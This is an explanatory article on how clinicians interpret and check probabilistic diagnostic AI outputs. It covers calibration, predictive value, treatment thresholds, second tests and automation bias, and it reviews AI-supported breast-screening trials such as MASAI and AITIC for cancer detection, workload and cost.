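# How clinicians use and check probabilistic AI diagnostic advice

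## From an AI score to a clinical decision

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient information, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing, laboratory results or a doctor's notes, to estimate what may be wrong. Hospitals and screening programmes use it to look for breast cancer on mammograms, tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in ward records. It usually produces a number, an alert that fires when the number is high enough, or a ranked list of possible diseases, rather than a finished diagnosis. Any of these outputs may be wrong for a given patient. A clinic using it has to decide who sees the output, when, and what happens to the patient next. The probability theory behind these decisions is simple and mostly predates the software.

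### What the score means

An AI score is a number that expresses how likely a patient is to have a disease. Although scores often run from 0 to 100%, they are true probabilities only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients who score 20% should have the disease. To check calibration, researchers group patients by score and plot the share of each group who had the disease against the group's average score. If the system is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

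A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They used data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it 91% of the time. This figure is the "area under the curve", or AUROC, that studies of medical AI commonly report. But the group contained 23% more cancers than the scores predicted, so the model understated the risk. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the 91% unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%.

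Miscalibration often comes from a change of population. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2026), a scoping review of AI that reads heart tracings, warns that models developed on high-risk patients may overstate risk in the general community. Only 3 of the 20 studies it reviewed reported calibration. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can offer diagnoses from a written case, add another difficulty. They assign a probability to each possible next word, but this is not the probability of the disease the word names, as *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) states in its subtitle. Where outcome data exist, miscalibration can be easy to correct. Van Calster and colleagues refitted the ADNEX scores to the outcomes in their own group with a simple regression, which brought the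 probabilities closer to the observed frequencies and left the ranking of the women unchanged. Until someone has compared a score with outcomes in the population a clinic serves, it is safer to treat the score as a ranking.

### How many alerts are right

A score leads to action when it reaches a threshold, at which the system sends an alert or staff handle the case differently. Four quantities describe how the system performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The number needed to evaluate, or 1 divided by PPV, is how many flagged cases staff must examine, on average, to find one true case.

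If a hospital runs a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 patients, 3% of whom have the disease, the system will flag 240 of the 300 patients who have it. It will also flag 10% of the 9,700 patients without the disease, which adds 970 false alerts. Of the 1,210 alerts, 240 are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 20%. If only 0.6% of the patients had the disease, the same system would produce 48 correct alerts and 994 false ones, and the PPV would fall to about 5%.

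| | 3% have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients among 10,000 | 300 | 60 |
| True alerts | 240 | 48 |
| False alerts | 970 | 994 |
| Ill patients missed | 60 | 12 |
| PPV | 19.8% | 4.6% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 5 | 22 |

The software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. The alert burden, the number of alerts staff must handle in a given time or per patient, falls only from 1,210 to 1,042, while the work needed to find one ill patient more than quadruples. If p is the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), then PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]. When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so PPV is low. A hospital therefore cannot predict how its alerts will perform from a vendor's sensitivity and specificity alone. Van Calster and colleagues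 note that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on an outcome that nobody knows yet when the alert fires, whereas PPV is conditional on the alert.

Low prevalence also makes negative results look more informative than they are. In the second column, an unflagged patient has about a 0.1% chance of being ill, but a system that never alerted anyone would still be right about 99.4% of patients. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review of 21 studies, concludes that clinicians should not use a negative AI result on its own to exclude a significant finding, both for this reason and because AI is less good at detecting subtle abnormalities.

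### Where to put the threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more disease but produces more false alerts. Some developers choose the threshold at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest, but this treats a missed cancer and a needless investigation as equally bad, which they almost never are. The alternative is to set the threshold according to the consequences of each kind of error, using a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains how the rule is derived.

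Let p now be the probability that one particular patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a person who has it, that is, how much better that person fares with treatment than without. Let H be the net harm of acting on a person who does not have it. On average, acting gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

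For ADNEX, the decision is between extensive cancer surgery and a conservative operation. If extensive surgery helps a woman with a malignant tumour nine times as much as it harms a woman with a benign one, then H is 1, B is 9 and the threshold is 1/10. Van Calster and colleagues report that 10% is the usual recommendation, but clinicians from several countries gave them values from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to 1.5. Statistical analysis of the model cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad the two mistakes are.

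The nine-to-one ratio applies only to a woman exactly at the threshold, and most of the flagged women are well above it. At 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Another 20 women with malignant tumours were below the threshold. To judge whether the model was worth using, one can calculate its "net benefit", which counts each necessary operation as one and subtracts a ninth for each unnecessary one. This gives 414/894 minus one ninth of 164/894, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on all 894 women. The gain is small because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating extensively on everyone was already a defensible policy at that threshold.

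Deciding whom to treat requires a calibrated score, unlike ranking patients, because the rule compares a probability with a ratio of harms. If the score is not a probability, the rule selects the wrong patients for treatment. Miscalibration near the threshold can leave patients worse off than treating everyone or no one would.

The rule has known weaknesses. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that few clinicians use it because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. It also fails when the definition of the disease includes the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because that event then counts in both the probability and the benefit. Patients also weigh harms differently, which changes the threshold. For example, an untreated disease might cause a serious event in 20% of patients, and a drug might halve that risk but seriously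 harm 2%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 20%. For a patient who dreads the drug's harm twice as much as the disease's, it is 40%. For alerts, the formula gives every false alarm the same H, but the fiftieth in a shift may do more damage than the first if the nurse has stopped reading them by then.

### Adding a second test

Many clinics would rather check a flagged patient than treat on the AI score alone. In the hospital where 3% of patients have the disease, the AI flags 1,210 patients, of whom 240 are ill. If all 1,210 get a second test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 216 of the ill patients and about 49 of the 970 others test positive again. PPV rises from 20% to about 82%. However, the second test misses 24 of the ill patients the AI flagged, and it cannot find the 60 the AI missed, because only flagged patients are tested. In total,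 84 of the 300 ill patients now go undetected, and overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%.

The figure of 82% depends on the assumption that the second test errs independently of the first, so that healthy people whom the AI wrongly flagged are no more likely than other healthy people to test positive on the second test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give an example in which this assumption fails badly. Patients in the Oxford area who had symptoms took a stool test twice for hidden blood, a sign of bowel cancer. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the errors had been independent, about 13 of them would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Something about those people, perhaps another cause of bleeding, produced a false positive both times. Only ten people in the data had cancer,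 so the study provides little evidence about missed cases.

If the second test confirmed about half of the 970 false alerts in the hospital example, as in Oxford, PPV would reach only 31%. This is the worst possible result for a test with 95% specificity, since it would wrongly flag no more than 485 of the 9,700 healthy patients. The value of a check therefore depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. A second AI trained on the same images may get the same cases wrong as the first, and so may a doctor who has already seen the first AI's answer. Independent verification is a check by a person, test or system that reaches its judgement without first seeing the AI's answer. This removes one source of shared error, but two readers who never confer can still both mistake the same harmless shadow for a tumour.

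Not every patient needs the second test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for deciding whether to test. Below the "testing" threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. The test can change what the doctor does only between the two. Suppose treatment is justified when the probability of disease is above 10%, and the second test is the one just described, free and without risk. A positive result raises a probability of 0.6% to 10%, and a negative result lowers a probability of 51% to 10%, so the test is useful from about 0.6% to 51%. Any cost or risk of the test narrows this range. In selective re-testing, a clinic applies this idea to AI by using the AI score to choose which cases to send to a further test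 or reader.

### Clinicians' own estimates

All of this assumes that the person who receives an alert can judge how much weight to give it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues tested that ability without AI in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). They gave 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care a paper survey with four ordinary cases, and asked them to estimate the probability of disease in each case before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel drew the correct ranges from published studies.

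Almost all the estimates were far too high. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, while the correct range was 3% to 9%. For pneumonia, the median estimate before the chest X-ray was 80%, while the evidence supported 25% to 42%, and 73% of respondents would have given antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. A fifth question supplied all the numbers. It asked how likely a person who tests positive is to be ill if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are not would test positive, so the correct answer is 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

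Most of the error came from respondents' estimates before the test, which were too high. Some then adjusted them by roughly the right amount, but a negative mammogram typically did not change their estimates at all. The survey has limits: just over half of the respondents were still in residency training, they had no reference tools, and many worked in academic centres, where disease is more common than in the cases described. One participant objected that estimating probability "isn't how you do medicine". Doctors may act more sensibly than they calculate, though the respondents' stated treatment choices give little support for this, since about 71% would have prescribed antibiotics for bacteria in the urine of a man with no urinary pain or difficulty. The worry for AI is that a physician who reads "95% specificity" as "95% likely to be ill" will treat an alert with a PPV of 20% as nearly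 certain.

Using a language model to estimate the probability only partly solved the problem, at least at first. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran the same cases 100 times each through GPT-4, a model since superseded. Its estimates had less error than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results, and it answered the 1-in-1,000 question correctly. After a positive exercise stress test, however, it put the chance of heart disease at 69%, close to the clinicians' 70% and far above the 2% to 11% that the evidence supported.

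### Where the AI enters the work

*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguished three roles for a new test: replacing an existing test, triage before it, and an add-on after it. An AI system can take any of these roles, and it can also work alongside the clinician during the reading.

When the AI assesses cases before a clinician does, its score determines who reviews them, how soon, or whether anyone does. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026), a plan for detecting eye damage from diabetes, describes programmes in which human graders review the images that the AI marks as likely positive, while clearly negative images may skip human grading. Early data from a Scottish pilot suggest that this cuts the graders' work by 40% to 50% without loss of sensitivity. The arithmetic of serial testing applies here, including the drawback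 that human graders may never see the images of a patient whom the AI wrongly passes over.

An AI that works alongside the clinician shows its score, or marks a suspicious region, while the clinician is examining the case. The final judgement combines the AI's assessment with the clinician's, and nobody can calculate its accuracy from the accuracy of each alone. The timing of the advice may matter a good deal. Brunyé, Mitroff and Elmore (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computer-aided diagnosis in diagnostic decisions*, treat this as an open research question. UCLA Health's summary of their paper, *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence*, explains that immediate advice can bias the reading, while later advice may better preserve the doctor's own reasoning and, in time, the doctor's skill.

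The AI can also be used after the clinician's reading, to catch missed cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the British GEMINI study, in which radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not lead them to dismiss a finding. If they decided that a woman needed no further examination but the AI had flagged her, senior readers looked again. This arrangement can detect more cancers, but it also adds work and false alarms.

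Finally, the AI can act instead of the clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease and returns a positive or negative result. No human grades the negative images. Researchers have proposed the same for normal chest X-rays, which make up the great majority of preventive examinations, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026).

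### Following the AI too much or too little

In every arrangement except the last, a clinician may accept the AI's advice or override it by deciding not to follow it. An override may be right or wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation. It produces errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, in which a clinician does nothing because no alert came. Errors of omission are harder to notice. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes how clinicians can take a low score or a missing alert as active reassurance. In the hospital example, the AI would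 give this reassurance about 60 patients who are ill.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026) links it to opaque systems and to doctors' sense that they have lost autonomy. Aversion can have a rational origin. If four in five alerts are false, a nurse who learns to dismiss them is usually right, but will eventually dismiss one of the 240 that are true. Better accuracy brings the risk of too much trust. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it is, so they may miss the few errors an accurate system makes.

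## Breast screening: letting the AI score decide how many radiologists read a mammogram

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence for AI that reads images, because researchers have tested it there in randomised trials, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes. In most European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. This practice, called double reading, was routine long before AI. If the two disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further examination, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

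Double reading finds a few more cancers than single reading but doubles the number of readings. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which it detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists find cancer in fewer than 1% of screened women, so nearly all the extra readings are of healthy women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report of Germany's PRAIM study, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer.

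Even two readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so programmes treat their rate as a main indicator of how well screening works. When researchers look back at the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of interval cancer cases. If an AI score can rank mammograms by how suspicious they are, a programme could use its second readings for the women most likely to need them.

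### How the MASAI trial sorted the mammograms

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea within Sweden's national programme, at four sites in the south-west. Women came for screening as usual, and only 0.2% of the first 80,000 opted out of the trial. After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. The women and the radiographers did not know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did.

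In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each whole-number score, which makes the score a ranking rather than a probability of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The 0.8% of examinations that the software failed to score went to ordinary double reading.

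Radiologists could see the score of every examination in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, which radiologists switched on after first looking at the unmarked images. The trial team withheld marks at lower scores because they might distract readers or cause false alarms. The software also flagged the most suspicious 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, which excluded one of the 16.

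*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists the cut-off of 10 as the vendor's default. In studies of stored mammograms with the same version of the software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of the interval cancers scored 10. A cut-off of 10 could therefore keep two readers for most of the detectable cancers while removing the second reader for about nine women in ten.

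The decision to show the score from the start is more controversial. Radiologists in Britain's GEMINI study read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, but Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is very rare among low scores, and to look harder when the score was high. This deliberately gives up independent verification. It is a reasonable use of prior probability if the score is good, but when the AI overlooks a cancer, its low score may lead the only radiologist who reads the mammogram to overlook it too.

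Lång and colleagues reported what happened to the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of the women scored 10, rather than the intended 10%, but they had 85% of the cancers. The 490 examinations with the extra flag contained 136 cancers, more than half of the total. Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 72% of those recalled had cancer.

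Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, including those at consensus meetings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. They recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false-positive recall. Lång and colleagues took the equal false-positive rates as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. However, false positives can reveal only errors of commission. If radiologists had read low-scoring mammograms less carefully than they should have, the evidence would appear later, as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

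### What the interval cancers show

That evidence came in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The analysis covered 105,915 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 cases), and the control group had 1.76 (about 93 cases). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more.

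MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers fixed this margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing the harm of such cancers against the saving in readings. The trial narrowly met its goal, because the upper end of the confidence interval was a ratio of 1.18, below the limit of 1.20.

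The whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1.00 to show that AI reduces interval cancers. The reported p value was 0.41, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result in absolute terms, as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

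Press accounts nonetheless reported a 12% reduction as an established effect. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI had "achieved" the reduction. The 12% is the trial's best single estimate and may be correct. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the same figure but describes it as non-significant. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

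The sensitivity result is statistically firmer. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports full-trial detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI had raised detection to 6.4 but left interval cancers at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

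It is harder to establish whether those additional cancers matter. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Apart from chance, the extra cancers are ones that would have gone undiagnosed for longer without AI. Some women therefore get an earlier diagnosis and perhaps easier treatment, but others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have caused harm.

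The evidence on whether finding more cancers benefits women is mixed. The expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it reads as a sign of benefit. But among the first 80,000 women, AI also raised the number of in situ cancers detected from 38 to 60. These cancers have not invaded surrounding tissue, and some never do. The next screening rounds should help to settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women if AI is bringing diagnoses forward.

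The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers: 75 invasive cancers against 89; 38 tumours larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced against 48; and 43 cancers of generally more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. All three differences favour the AI group, which is encouraging, but the categories overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

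MASAI's results also come from one reading centre, one AI program, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A centre with less experienced radiologists cannot assume that one of them reading with an AI score would do as well.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, including the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. Those low-scoring mammograms made up about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group, and radiologists found six cancers among them. A programme could save far more labour by not reading such mammograms, if it accepted missing the few cancers they contain.

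Spain's AITIC trial compared this approach with standard double reading in 31,301 women. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba described the trial in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). In standard double reading, two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's verdict. In the AI strategy, examinations that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

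The trial was paired, applying both strategies to each woman's images, whereas MASAI assigned each woman to only one. Pairing removes chance differences between groups, so a trial needs fewer women to detect a difference in the number of cancers found. But doctors must examine any woman recalled under either strategy, so a cancer that the AI strategy misses and standard reading catches is found before it could become an interval cancer. A paired trial can count such misses, but it cannot show what would happen to women if a programme used the AI strategy alone.

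With AI, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), too much to meet the trial's non-inferiority criterion. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, but wrongly says they met this criterion.

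These figures imply about seven extra recalls for each additional cancer detected. Under standard reading, about one recalled woman in eight had cancer, so the extra recalls were roughly as likely to find cancer as the existing ones. The AI strategy had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for recall, and a programme that already recalls too many women might reasonably reject it.

The AI strategy's effect on cancer detection and recall differed between two types of imaging. A standard, or 2D, mammogram is a flat image in which layers of tissue overlap, so normal tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. The AI strategy cut the workload by similar amounts in both, 62.1% for 2D mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. With 2D mammography, it found 1.6 more cancers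 per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, while with tomosynthesis the detection and recall rates remained stable. One possible explanation is that radiologists already find most of the visible cancers in the slices, so the AI can add less. If so, AI would save work in a clinic that uses tomosynthesis but would not find more cancer. The saving may be more useful there, because tomosynthesis takes about 50% longer to read, according to the review *Deep learning in breast imaging*.

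If nobody reads low-risk mammograms, a screening programme needs another way to act on symptoms that women report, and accuracy figures don't capture this need. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 resulted from reported symptoms, such as a lump.

### Replacing a reader or adding one

An AI can also act as a reader itself. ScreenTrustCAD, a paired Swedish trial with 55,581 women, compared standard double reading with reading by one radiologist plus AI, two radiologists plus AI, and AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the version with two radiologists plus AI, neither radiologist saw the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to the consensus meeting even if both had judged the mammogram normal.

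Sossavi and colleagues tabulate results from ScreenTrustCAD and the early MASAI analysis. Together with the AITIC results, these show how the designs compare. Each pair of figures gives the result with AI first, then the result with standard double reading.

| Design | Radiologists per mammogram, before any consensus meeting | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,000 women | 1 or 2, depending on score | 6.1 / 5.1 | 2.2% / 2.0% |
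| AITIC | 0 or 2, depending on score | 7.3 / 6.3 | 5.5% / 4.8% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI | 1 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 2.8% / 2.9% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists plus AI | 2 | 4.8 / 4.5 | 3.1% / 2.9% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | 0 | 4.4 / 4.5 | 1.6% / 2.9% |

The comparison is valid within each row. Between rows, the women, the recall habits and the software all differ.

Sossavi and colleagues also pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Designs that used the score for triage found about as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.02, interval 0.98 to 1.07), with 11% fewer recalls and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. Replacing one reader with AI also found about as many cancers (ratio 0.98, interval 0.92 to 1.05), but its effect on recalls varied widely between studies. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader may just move work from reading to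 arbitration, the step that settles disagreements.

The finding that triage reduces recalls conflicts with AITIC, possibly because of the studies' methods. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective. Most of the others were simulations that combined AI scores with decisions radiologists had made years earlier. If a simulation removes the low-risk mammograms and keeps the old decisions on the others, recalls can only fall. In AITIC, radiologists read the remaining mammograms with the AI's support and recalled more women. The trial is the better guide to recalls because its radiologists made new decisions.

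### Fewer readings and fewer hours

The 44% cut in readings in MASAI does not show that work fell by 44%, because Lång and colleagues did not measure time. They estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, the readings saved would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated such savings as a share of radiologists' total work. They collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway and timed readings from the national screening database. Excluding readings of more than ten minutes, the median reading took 25 seconds and the mean 41 seconds. They assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Double reading of about 247,000 examinations in 2024 then took 6.5 working years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. Breast radiologists spend most of their time on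 other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI for every examination would free about 4.5% of their time. Hovda and colleagues consider this the largest cut that current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act allow.

Additional recalls can cancel that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, the same as for 60 readings. Replacing one reader saves one minute per woman screened, so the gain disappears if one more woman in 60 is recalled, an increase of 1.7 percentage points. With the measured mean reading time of 41 seconds, an increase of 1.1 points would cancel the gain. In their example, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% adds 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 that AI saves.

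By this measure, MASAI still saved time overall. It saved almost 37,000 readings, about 615 hours at a minute each, and added 44 recalls, or 44 hours. For every 1,000 women in AITIC, the AI strategy would save about 21 hours of reading and add about seven hours of assessment, so recalls would take up a third of the time saved. These figures are rough because they apply Norwegian times to Swedish and Spanish results. They may also overstate the saving, because the readings that triage removes are probably the quick ones. Nobody has established whether radiologists read faster or slower with a score on the screen.

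### A threshold that did not travel

Every design that relies on a score needs its threshold to mean the same thing in the clinic as it did in development. An evaluation of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shows how badly a threshold can fail to carry over. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screen, so all the sensitivities look low. The AI found 54.1% of these cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, and the first human reader found 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%.

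The team then connected the system to two London services for about two months, from late 2023. It scored new mammograms as they arrived, but its results did not affect any woman's care. The initial thresholds came from older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. If the AI had been the second reader, it would have sent a large number of disagreements to arbitration.

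The system still ranked mammograms well, with an area under the curve for individual breasts of 0.98 on both the older and the newer images. But the distribution of scores had changed, and Kelly and colleagues identify several likely causes from the eight-year gap between the two datasets. The services had introduced newer X-ray machines, and in the stored data one of the newer machine models had already produced an AI recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers' specificity had also risen, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of women differed as well.

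The researchers used the new local data to raise the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. At the first service, the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the human reader, which met the target. At the second, it fell only to 10%, still about twice the human rate. Results also varied a good deal from week to week, so a service checking its own figures could easily confuse chance variation with drift.

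Recall rates were the only practical signal at that stage, because interval cancers take years to appear and the two services together found just 73 cancers during the study. But a recall rate shows only how often the system flags women, not whether it flags the right ones. A screening service would do well to run a new system silently on its own mammograms before letting it influence any decisions, and to repeat the check whenever equipment changes.

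It should do the same when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers scored 10 barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. After the update, MASAI's rule of two readers for a score of 10 would therefore send a different group of women to double reading, even though the cutoff is still 10.

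The British data also show how arbitration can reduce the time AI saves. When Kelly and colleagues simulated the AI replacing the second reader, human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. Counting each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, they estimated a 32.1% saving in time. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so more of the remaining work there would fall to the scarcer staff who can arbitrate.

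### Whether it saves money

Two economic models reach favourable conclusions, for different reasons. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They used the rule at Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read mammograms that the AI scores from 8 to 10. Using AI would avoid 11,810 human readings, worth €20,703, but the licence would cost €20,840. The model assumes that a reading costs €2.70 and the AI €1.90 per examination, so removing the second reader for 70% of women saves about as much as the software costs. With MASAI's rule, under which fewer women have two readers, screening would be €5,394 cheaper than standard double reading.

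The model's overall saving of €59,320 comes almost entirely from cheaper cancer treatment. This saving depends on the assumption that every additional cancer found by AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which roughly halves the interval cancer rate in the model. The final MASAI results, published later, do not support this. The estimated reduction was 12%, and the most favourable end of the confidence interval was 35%. The estimated health gain of 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life weighted by health) per 1,000 women rests on the same assumption and is probably too high.

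In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) used the accuracy results from ScreenTrustCAD to model the NHS programme. Replacing one of two readers with AI saved £31 per woman invited, over her lifetime, and added 0.00019 QALYs, which is less than two hours of healthy life. Adding AI to two human readers cost £73 more per woman than standard reading, or £317,423 per QALY gained, far above their £20,000 threshold for good value. The savings are larger than in Sweden mainly because a reading costs £25.11 in this model, about ten times the Swedish figure, so a programme's own cost per reading is the first thing to check when estimating whether AI would pay for itself.

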